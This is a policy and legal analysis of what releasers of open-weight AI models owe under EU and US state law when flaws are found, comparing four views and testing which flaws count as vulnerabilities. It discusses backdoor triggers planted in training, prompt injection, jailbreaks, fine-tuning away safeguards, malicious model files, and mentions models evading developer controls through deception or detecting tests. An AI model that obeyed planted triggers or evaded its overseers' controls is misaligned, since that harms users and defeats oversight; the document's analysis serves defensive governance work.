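The first case is a company that publishes a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and sells access to the same model on its own servers. The paid service does not make the company a manufacturer, because software that runs remotely and that customers only access online is generally not a product under the CRA, according to Addleshaw Goddard's report on the final guidance. For the downloadable weights, the Commission's draft contains examples that support either answer. A free VPN app through which users can buy extra servers is commercial, because the app is the channel for the sale. The free "community" edition of a paid program is not commercial, and the company is its steward. The weights are more like the community edition, since anyone can run them without dealing with the company.

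The company is therefore more likely to count as a steward, but this depends on the licence. Under terms like those of Llama 4, the weights would not be free and open-source software. The company would be giving them away for business reasons, and it would probably count as a manufacturer with the full set of duties.

The steward's role also requires sustained support. A company that uploads a model and then provides no support may have no duties at all, since the draft accepts that a legal person can publish free software without being either its manufacturer or its steward. This gives releasers some reason to provide less support. The dispute over whether a manufacturer can also be a steward does not affect a company that sells only an online service, but it would if the company also sold, say, a desktop application.

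*EU CRA*, a blog post on the Act, discusses one legal weakness in the exemption for unmonetised software. Almost everything in the Act about open source is in the recitals, which form its preamble, and the Court of Justice held in 1998 that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. The exemption probably still holds, because Recital 18 explains what "commercial activity" means in the articles and does not contradict them.

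A university whose lab publishes weights free of charge with a research paper is not a manufacturer if it earns nothing from the model. Company sponsorship would not change this, since the Commission disregards how developers finance free software. Some income might not change it either, because the Act has a rule for non-profit organisations, which the Commission's draft applies even to a browser that earns money from search engines.

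The university could be a steward, but only if it intends the model for commercial use, supports it systematically and keeps it viable. Most research releases don't meet the last two conditions, so the university probably has neither role. A research institute that publishes a series of models, maintains them and encourages companies to build on them is much closer to being a steward. However, it cannot be one if the licence forbids commercial use, because the model is then neither free software in the Act's sense nor intended for commercial activities.

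The last releaser is an individual who fine-tunes somebody else's model and posts the copy on Hugging Face. An individual cannot be a steward, and this one is not a manufacturer because the copy is free. The individual therefore has no duties, however many people use the copy, and a donation link would not change that. But if only paying subscribers could download the model or its updates, the Commission's draft would treat the payments as a price, and the individual would be a manufacturer with essentially the same duties as a company.

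### When fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

Some lawyers think the manufacturer's duties under the CRA can extend to those who fine-tune a model. The CRA places these duties on anyone who "substantially modifies" a product and supplies it commercially. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The law firm CMS regards fine-tuning as a "strong indicator" of such a change.

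That is plausible for some fine-tuning. A company that adapts a general chat model to control industrial machinery has changed the model's purpose. Training a model to write in a company's house style changes very little. Removing a model's safety training is harder to classify, because the Act's requirements concern matters such as unauthorised access and data integrity, and people disagree about whether they also cover a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions.

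The view also has limited practical effect. Article 22 applies only if the modifier makes the product available on the market, so it does not cover an individual who posts a copy free of charge. A business that builds a fine-tuned model into its own product is already a manufacturer, as CMS says, because it sells the whole product under its own name. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the final guidance distinguishes this integration from modification. The seminar slides *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) describe a chain in which a startup fine-tunes Llama 3.1 and another company sells a product containing the result, but they do not settle who should be responsible. Under the text of the Act, the company selling the product is responsible. The CMS view matters mainly for the startup, if it sells the fine-tuned model as a standalone product.

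The final guidance limits a modifier's duties to the modified part when the change does not affect the security of the whole product. Under this rule, the startup might be responsible only for its own changes if it released an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights that users load alongside the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the weights, so there is no modified part to assess separately.

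### The AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does refer to models explicitly. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that it applies once somebody makes a model available in the EU, for example by publishing it on Hugging Face. A releaser can be exempt under the CRA but bound by the AI Act, or the reverse, because the two laws use different tests. According to inno3's comparison, the CRA's exemption depends on commercial activity, while the AI Act's depends on the licence and on what the developer has published, although the developer is also expected not to monetise the model.

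Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has imposed four basic duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The other two duties have little to do with security. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* describes the usual obligations as documentation, tools that disclose information about a model, and compliance with copyright and privacy rules. Article 53 does not require releasers to accept vulnerability reports or to fix vulnerabilities.

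Fine-tuners face a higher threshold under the AI Act than under the CRA. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Very few fine-tuned models come near that.

The exemption does not cover models that the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A rough estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including this one, into compliance.

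Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition depends on harm, a provider has no incident to report when a researcher discovers a backdoor that nobody has used. Fatal medical advice from a model may be an incident even if no attack or vulnerability was involved.

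The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to help show compliance, comes closer to addressing vulnerability handling. Its safety and security chapter suggests ways to monitor a model after release, including reporting channels and bug bounties (payments for finding flaws). These are only examples, and the Code is voluntary. Its commitment to protect a model's weights ends once the developer makes them available for download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Code steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring after release is so difficult. Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code.

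The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) lists as Regulation 2026/1744. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, those rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. The obligations for general-purpose models kept their original date, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

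Article 15, one of the high-risk rules, is the AI Act's most specific security requirement. It requires providers to make their systems resistant to attacks such as data poisoning. Because it applies to the system, the duty falls on the integrator that sells recruitment software, not on the publisher of the model inside it. Taylor Wessing explains that if the software is also a CRA product and meets the CRA's requirements, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

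### Incident reporting in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on the largest models, and neither exempts developers who publish the weights. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so neither would cover Llama 3.1 405B. The heaviest obligations apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

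| Law | Event to report | Deadline | General duty to fix reported vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay; under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | None |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | None |

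California's list of critical safety incidents fits open-weight models badly. It includes unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, which can hardly happen once the developer has let everyone download them. It also includes a model's escape from its developer's control with similar results, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An ordinary jailbreak or prompt injection would not qualify, however many people used it. The law also requires large developers to publish their security practices, but only for "unreleased" weights.

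A releaser may also not know that an incident has occurred. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see some of what users do with it, but one that has only published the weights will usually learn of an incident from the news, an integrator or the police. The deadlines start when the developer discovers or establishes the incident, so they put little pressure on a developer that has no means of finding out.

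### Liability for missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer when a defective product injures them, damages their private property or destroys their personal files. Unlike the other laws in this section, it does not require anyone to handle vulnerabilities or report incidents. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and for the first time expressly covers software, whether the user downloads it or reaches it online. A company that falls outside the CRA because it sells only remote access can therefore still be liable under the directive.

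Under Article 11 of the Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and supplying them was within its control. The recitals make clear that this creates no separate duty to supply updates, and that a manufacturer should not be liable because an owner failed to install one. For a releaser of weights, much would depend on what counts as "control", because it can publish a corrected version, if it is able to make one, but cannot install it on users' machines.

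It is again uncertain whether bare weights are a product. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software but excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". In its draft CRA guidance, the European Commission noted the odd result that source code can be a product under the CRA but not under the Directive. A releaser could argue that weights, as a file of numbers, are also information. That argument would be weaker for a release that includes everything needed to run the model.

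The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers offer non-commercially. University labs and individual fine-tuners would therefore normally not be liable under it, provided their licences qualify. The position of a company that gives away weights and sells access is less certain, because the CRA's detailed guidance on community editions does not apply to the Directive. If an exempt model causes harm inside a commercial product, the injured person can claim from the integrator, and it is no defence that the defective component was free.

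## Four views of what releasers owe

Current law leaves it uncertain what a releaser must do when somebody finds a flaw in a published model. Public debate about open weights has mostly not addressed the separate question of what releasers ought to do. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, technology firms defended open weights in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. The signatories and their critics disagreed about how far governments should restrict open models, but they hardly discussed who should answer a researcher who reports a flaw a year after publication.

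Both sides accept that a releaser cannot take published weights back. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that businesses inherit the flaws of the models they build on, and that a releaser cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt its updates.

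People disagree about what releasers owe. Four positions stand out, and an invented case makes them easier to compare. A company publishes the weights of a chat model, and a software firm builds the model into a program that drafts letters for clinics. A year later, a researcher discovers a hidden trigger that makes the model ignore the clinic's instructions if a certain phrase appears in a patient's email.

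### Releasers as manufacturers

On one view, a company that publishes weights in the course of its business has made a product and should take on the duties the CRA gives manufacturers, including reporting, fixes and a support period. In the clinic case, the releaser would have to offer a corrected model or some other effective remedy, and announce which versions contain the trigger.

Nobody seems to have defended this position in full. The closest text is Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants commercial distributors of open-weight models, including cloud providers, hosts and companies that sell fine-tuning, to bear "proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms". He bases this on the no-fault liability in the EU's Product Liability Directive. But he asks only for liability after harm occurs, not for a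 reporting channel, updates or a support period, and most of the paper is an argument against restricting open weights. The full position therefore has to combine Gomes's reasoning about liability with the CRA's list of duties.

On that reasoning, a company that has to pay for the harm its models cause will spend more on safeguards before it distributes them. A duty to repair would create a similar incentive earlier, because a researcher's report would trigger it even if nobody had been hurt.

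The releaser is also best placed to investigate a flaw because it has the training data, the training code and the hardware. The clinic's software supplier usually has none of these. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that when many applications depend on a few base models, an unresolved flaw in one of those models can make the applications fail together. If the releaser corrects the model, each integrator only has to test and install the new version. Otherwise every integrator has to work out its own defence, and some will never hear of the problem.

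Companies often have business reasons for giving a model away, and *Beyond the Binary* lists several. A free model can turn a capability that competitors sell into a cheap commodity, attract outside developers, or increase demand for the company's other products. If publishing weights is part of how a company makes money, handling vulnerabilities is arguably one of the costs, despite the objection that the model was free.

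Releasers cannot recall a model, but that does not defeat this view either. A company that sells routers also cannot make their owners install an update, and the CRA requires it only to supply one. Under the same rule, the releaser in the clinic case would have to publish a corrected version but not find and replace every copy of the old one.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, by the security researcher Alfonso De Gregorio, contains a more serious objection. De Gregorio criticises broad liability rules, such as the duty of "reasonable care" against critical risks in SB 1047, a 2024 California proposal. Such rules burden developers of open-weight models more than companies that keep their weights private, because open-weight developers cannot see or control what people do with their models. This is a good argument against making releasers answer for every misuse of a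 model, but it is weaker against a duty to correct a flaw that somebody has already reported, because the releaser can do that without monitoring users.

Gomes accepts that liability influences commercial companies but does little about misuse by anyone else. Gomes also cites, apparently with approval, a proposal from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk models from liability. A duty modelled on EU law would also exempt most non-commercial releases. If a university had published the model in the clinic case, the university would then owe nothing, although the trigger would be just as dangerous to patients. Above all, a duty to supply fixes makes sense only if releasers can produce them.

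### Releasers as stewards

Releasers could instead owe roughly what the CRA requires of stewards: a contact for reports, a public policy on handling them, and cooperation with researchers and authorities. Honest notices would be a natural addition, though the Act does not require them of stewards. The releaser would state which versions have a flaw, whether it intends to correct them, and when it will stop maintaining the model, but it would not promise a fix. In the clinic case, it would confirm the trigger, warn users, and tell them if it had no remedy.

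Cattell and colleagues come closest to this position with their proposal for "coordinated flaw disclosure". They wrote it for AI vendors in general, not specifically for companies that publish weights. Two of the three authors worked at Hugging Face.

Their process depends on the model card. Under "intent", the vendor would describe the model's purpose and give measurable goals where possible. For example, the maker of a malware detector might state that the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. Under "scope", the vendor would list known problems that it cannot or does not intend to resolve within a year. In one of their sample entries, the vendor warns that a language model has no protections and that prompt injection is out of scope. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the published intent and scope.

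A researcher would submit a set of inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor would first check whether the examples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour is within the scope of the card and contradicts the stated intent. If the vendor rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the vendor would not show to the researcher. After accepting a report, the vendor would keep the examples and test later versions against them, since a flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next.

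The main argument for this approach is that it requires only what releasers can deliver. Cattell and colleagues contrast ordinary software vulnerabilities, which have clear remedies, with problems in a model, which may require the vendor to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. A small laboratory may be unable to do any of these, but it can answer an email and publish a warning. The warning would help the clinic's software supplier even without a fix, because the supplier could block the phrase, switch to another model or have a person check each letter.

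Notices could also cover the end of a model's life. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* mentions proposals for retiring unsafe or obsolete models, and infers that developers may have "stewardship obligations that go beyond initial release". If a releaser announced in March that it would stop reading reports in December, an integrator would have time to find a replacement.

Some releasers might accept these duties voluntarily if they gained something in return. De Gregorio proposes tax credits, grants or protection from liability for developers who follow good practice in testing, documentation and release. De Gregorio would also encourage or require developers to label the offensive capabilities they discover in testing, such as writing malicious code.

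A releaser could abuse the scheme by declaring nearly everything out of scope. Cattell and colleagues accept that some exclusions are legitimate. Mistral, for instance, intended its early base model for other companies to fine-tune and build into larger systems, and many possible reports would therefore not apply to it. Cattell and colleagues also found the model card too sparse for their process.

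The proposal guards against abuse with a "common use" clause. If a certain share of users adopted the model for a purpose its model card did not mention, the vendor would have to accept reports about that purpose too. The panel could also decide that a serious problem should be published even though it was out of scope. But the panel would have power over a releaser only if the releaser agreed to take part or a law required it to.

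Under the proposal, the vendor is supposed to start mitigating a flaw when the panel upholds a report, which is more than the CRA requires of stewards. Cattell and colleagues set no deadline for mitigation and no support period, so this duty is still much lighter than a manufacturer's.

The comparison with stewards fits a non-profit group that coordinates volunteers much better than a company that publishes weights. The company usually employs the people who trained the model and can tell them to work on a flaw, so the case for giving it light duties has to rest on how hard models are to repair, or on the public value of free releases.

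### Duties that follow control

Another view is that the duties should be divided among everyone who handles a model, according to what each can decide. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) makes this case most directly. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building and managing websites.

A company that keeps its weights private usually trains the model, runs it and decides who may use it. Releasing the weights divides these roles among different parties. In Buytaert's scheme, the model's creator is responsible for testing it and deciding whether to release it, and the host for showing where the files came from and checking their integrity. Product builders are responsible for the data and tools they connect to the model and for the actions they let it take, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

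Much of the harm a model can do depends on the product around it. In one of Buytaert's examples, a coding assistant's model writes a database command, and whether the command runs depends on the permissions set by the assistant's builders and the database's operators. In the clinic case, the hidden trigger may cause little more than a strange draft if the program can only draft letters and a receptionist reads each one before sending it. The trigger is far more dangerous if the program can open patient records and send emails by itself. The software supplier decides how much the program can do, and the releaser may not know that the supplier exists.

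Buytaert argues that governments should regulate each of these decisions separately. More than a decade ago, Buytaert wanted something like the US drug regulator for software, but now considers cars a better comparison, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for an agency to approve one by one. With cars, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and bars can lose their licences.

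The strongest form of this view would place the duties on integrators and hosts instead of releasers. Buytaert does not go that far, since creators would still have to test their models. Drupal's own practice also conflicts with the strongest form. Its security team follows coordinated disclosure and publishes fixes, because Drupal controls the next version of its code even though it does not control the websites that use it. A releaser likewise controls the next version of its model, so the principle could support a duty to correct that version, although Buytaert does not discuss this.

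De Gregorio comes closer to the strong form, arguing that regulators should focus on how companies use AI in areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. They should avoid placing excessive burdens on the developers of the underlying models, because a developer's own controls stop working once people run the model themselves. De Gregorio would also require application makers, rather than model developers, to watermark AI-generated text and images, because anyone who holds the weights can often remove a watermark. But De Gregorio also favours controls on the release of specific dangerous capabilities, and so only partly shares this view.

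The Microsoft letter makes the related argument that when anyone can examine a model, many teams can find and fix its vulnerabilities. This is a reason to expect useful work from integrators and independent researchers. However, the letter does not propose requiring anyone to do this work, and a team that fixes its own copy has no duty to tell others.

Gomes would move control from the weights to the hardware, arguing that restrictions on weights drive people towards foreign suppliers and unsupervised copies because files are easy to duplicate. Advanced chips are hard to duplicate, and very few companies make them. Gomes proposes that new AI chips contain a tamper-resistant module that would log training runs above a certain size, allow the most capable models to run only as approved copies, and check in regularly with an oversight body. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its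 capability. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would supervise the system. To guard against abuse, several parties would have to approve any enforcement, and independent auditors would review it.

These rules would do little for the clinic. Nobody can tell from a log of training runs which version of a model contains a trigger, and the chips people already own would stay outside the system for years. The rule on approved copies is also hard to reconcile with weights that anyone may download and run. Gomes's proposals on liability are more relevant, because they place responsibility on companies that deploy modified models and on platforms that host deployments the chips have not verified.

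The main problem with relying on integrators is that each sees only its own product. The clinic's supplier could block the phrase in its program without learning why it worked, and other companies that use the same model would remain exposed. People who run the model directly would have no integrator to protect them.

Buytaert concedes that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release, and would let a government block one under two conditions. First, there must be clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than existing models and tools do. Second, blocking the release must meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just shift access to another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, but thought it "just a matter of time".

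### Duties before release

Others conclude that if nobody can recall a model, releasers should do most of their work before release, and should do more for more capable models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) states that irreversibility makes "every pre-release action all the more important".

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published the model's weights, which people download more than three million times a month.

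Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could remain fully open. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox" without obtaining its weights.

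The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, which would develop them with specialists in areas such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. One possible method is the "safety case", in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn that without common standards, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a comparable one with few precautions.

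Tse and colleagues set out a more detailed procedure. Their framework deserves attention because its sponsors are Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Assessment | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights, documents the model and monitors its effects through feedback channels |
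| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions | Releases the model in stages, or limits access to approved users or an online service while it evaluates the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm, for example from cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

A developer who follows the framework must assess the model it plans to publish and estimate what a skilled, well-funded outsider could turn it into. To make that estimate, the developer must try to remove the model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harmful tasks. Zingg and colleagues likewise say that developers should check a model's security before release, assuming that an adversary will tamper with it.

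Tse and colleagues base the amount of work on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model better than all of them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model about equal to them would need only standard evaluations, and one well below that level would need only simple checks.

The proposal gives no formula for assigning a model to a zone. Developers would weigh society's ability to withstand the harm against the model's capabilities, who might misuse it and where it might run. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and not another.

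Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions. The company then widened access and offered the model as an online service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues explain that a staged release lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model.

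Developers of closed models also support testing before release. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei opposed a ban on open weights but called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders, arguing that in biology a capable model might help an attacker produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with companies that give their weights away. Amodei denies that this is the motive, and the proposal would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

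Most of these proposals concern people who would use a model to attack others. In the clinic's case, its own copy of the model is under attack, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons would not reveal the hidden trigger. Developers could also search for triggers, but Zingg and colleagues note that the training data of leading models is too large to inspect in the necessary depth. Even a careful developer may therefore publish a model with a trigger in it, and someone then has to deal with the report.

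Supporters of this view offer much less on that point. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the wider ecosystem. Casper and colleagues leave incident reporting and replacing hazardous models out of their technical paper, but stress that such measures may still be crucial. Testing before release is therefore better seen as adding to vulnerability handling than as replacing it.

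The supporters make other concessions. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that verified access and sandboxes cost money to build and run. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would have to include even the Chinese government.

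### Where the views part

Someone can hold more than one of these four positions. A company could test a model carefully before release and still accept reports afterwards, and Buytaert and De Gregorio each combine duties for integrators with some form of control over release. The sharpest disagreement is about who has to act when somebody finds a flaw in a model that is already public. Much of this disagreement is over six practical questions, and each view depends on particular answers to them.

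| Question | Releasers as manufacturers | Releasers as stewards | Duties follow control | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws count as vulnerabilities? | A definition clear enough to enforce, covering at least some of the model's behaviour | Whatever contradicts an honest statement of the model's purpose and limits | Mainly weaknesses in the finished product | Mainly dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards that tests can detect |
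| Where should reports go? | To the releaser, and to the authorities if attackers exploit the flaw | To the releaser, who warns everyone else | To whoever controls the faulty part, with a way to pass reports on | To the releaser, mostly from testers before publication |
| Can a releaser fix a published model? | Yes, and enough users will install the fix | Often not, but a warning still helps | Perhaps not, but integrators can contain the flaw | Not reliably |
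| How long could support last? | Several years, at a cost the releaser can bear | Until an end date that the releaser announces | For the life of each integrator's product | It matters little, because later support achieves little |
| Can non-commercial developers cope? | The law can exempt them without leaving too large a gap | Yes, because the duties are cheap | Yes, because businesses carry most of the burden | Yes, if strict testing applies only to the most capable models |
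| Which releasers can the law reach? | Commercial releasers, including foreign ones | Most established releasers, by law or by consent | Few need to be within reach if integrators and hosts are | Every developer of highly capable models, in every country |

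## Which flaws in a model should count as vulnerabilities

The scope of a duty to handle vulnerabilities depends on how "vulnerability" is defined. In the CRA, the European Union defines one as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Under the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which the CRA relies on for the term, a "cyber threat" is any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. Read literally, the two definitions cover almost anything that can go wrong with a model. For example, a chat model that gives dangerous instructions to a persistent user is "susceptible" to persuasion, and the result could harm other people.

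Other parts of the Act suggest a narrower meaning. The duty in Part II of Annex I to remedy vulnerabilities applies "in relation to the risks posed to" products, which suggests that it covers attacks on the product and not whatever people do with it. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies only when somebody acts without the system owner's permission, so it would not cover people who misuse a model on their own computers.

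The CRA does not explain how to apply its definition to doubtful cases, but the CVE catalogue has detailed rules. These rules are not law, though the EU's vulnerability database is built around CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The organisations that issue CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the product uses AI.

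### Five test cases

| Case | Is there a defect? | Who is the attacker? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when a model file loads | Yes, in the file or in the program that loads it | Whoever planted the code or exploits the bug | The releaser, the host or the loading program's maintainers |
| Hidden trigger planted in training | Yes, in the weights | Whoever poisoned the training, possibly the releaser | The releaser, if honest; integrators in part |
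| Susceptibility to planted instructions | Disputed, because language models in general share it | An outsider who writes text that the model will read | Mainly the integrator |
| Jailbreak | Arguably, in safety training that was never complete | Usually the user | Whoever runs the model |
| Safeguards removed by fine-tuning | None in the released files | The person who holds the copy | Nobody, once the weights are public |

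Code that runs when a model is loaded is the easiest case, and attackers do use it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hosts over six weeks in spring 2026 and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. Two of these were real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and users downloaded it 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

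The true number may be higher, because Ali and Case counted a model only if it did something harmful while they watched. An earlier study they cite found 91 malicious models among 705,000, but it used a different method, so the two figures do not show that attacks are becoming more common. Scanner warnings are a poor guide to the number of attacks. CMS reports that one platform's scanning partner had about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, and in another test Ali and Case cite, 84% of the flagged models were false alarms. Scanners also miss real attacks. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41 models.

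A malicious upload is not really a vulnerability, however. The CVE rules exclude general-purpose code written to be malicious, and the host has to remove the file because reporting it to the uploader would mean reporting it to the attacker. A releaser's duty would cover ordinary mistakes, such as a bug in its own loading script. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes unsafe loading to the file format and the program that opens it, and notes that converting the model to a safe format removes the risk. A releaser can do that conversion itself.

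Hidden triggers also fit the CRA's definition well, since an attacker who knows the trigger can use the model against its users. The CVE rules allow, but do not require, issuers to treat a backdoored product as having a vulnerability. NVIDIA opposes CVE numbers for models in almost every other case, but accepts that one may be useful here because the poisoned weights are a specific, trackable file.

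Zingg and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove that the developer, and not an outsider, planted the trigger. A duty to respond therefore should not depend on proof that the releaser was at fault. For the same reason, a researcher who reports a trigger privately could be reporting it to the person who planted it, in which case an embargo would protect only the attacker.

Planted instructions clearly involve an attacker and a victim, but people disagree about where the defect is. CWE, a list of weakness types that accompanies the CVE catalogue, has an entry called *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* that places the defect in how an application builds its prompts from outside data. CMS likewise says the vulnerability typically arises when a company integrates the model into a product.

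Under a general CVE rule for products that rely on one another, if there is a secure way to use the shared function, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. A program that drafts letters for a receptionist to check is arguably a secure way to use a model that planted instructions can mislead, but there may be no secure way to build a program that reads strangers' emails and acts on them unsupervised. The fault would then lie in the model, but other language models share it, so a CVE number would not help anyone choose a safer one. The integrator should therefore usually handle the problem, but the releaser should be responsible if the model is much easier to mislead than its model card states.

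Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on whose system it affects. If a patient uses a jailbreak to get another patient's letter from a clinic's chat program, that is an ordinary breach of confidentiality, and the vulnerability is in the clinic's program. When someone jailbreaks a model on their own laptop, nobody has attacked a computer system, although the model's output might later help them harm someone.

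The CVE rules would usually exclude the laptop case, because under them getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective. The rules do not mention safety training, but it is imperfect in the same way. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* describes a similar early conclusion by the CVE programme's AI working group. Prompt injections that merely evade a filter generally do not qualify for a CVE number, but those that expose personal data or hidden functions can.

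Removing safeguards by fine-tuning is the weakest candidate. Under the CVE rules, a well-documented or commonly understood change that an authorised user makes to a product's settings should not count as a vulnerability. Someone who fine-tunes their own copy under the model's licence is in much the same position. There might be an exception for releasers who claim too much, by analogy with physical attacks, which the rules normally exclude unless the maker claims that its product resists them. If a releaser advertised that its safeguards survive fine-tuning and a researcher cheaply removed them that way, the researcher would have found a vulnerability. Without such a claim, the researcher has only confirmed a general property of open weights, which developers have to consider before release.

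### What the CVE catalogue records

Most AI entries in the CVE catalogue concern the software around models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and classed 1.57% of them, roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in libraries. The other third, 0.52% of all entries, involved attacks that exploit the model's own behaviour. These figures are approximate because they depend on the agents' judgement, and they cover only flaws that people reported and the programme accepted.

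Similarly, the programme's AI working group thinks most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including model-loading bugs and prompt injection, should receive a CVE number.

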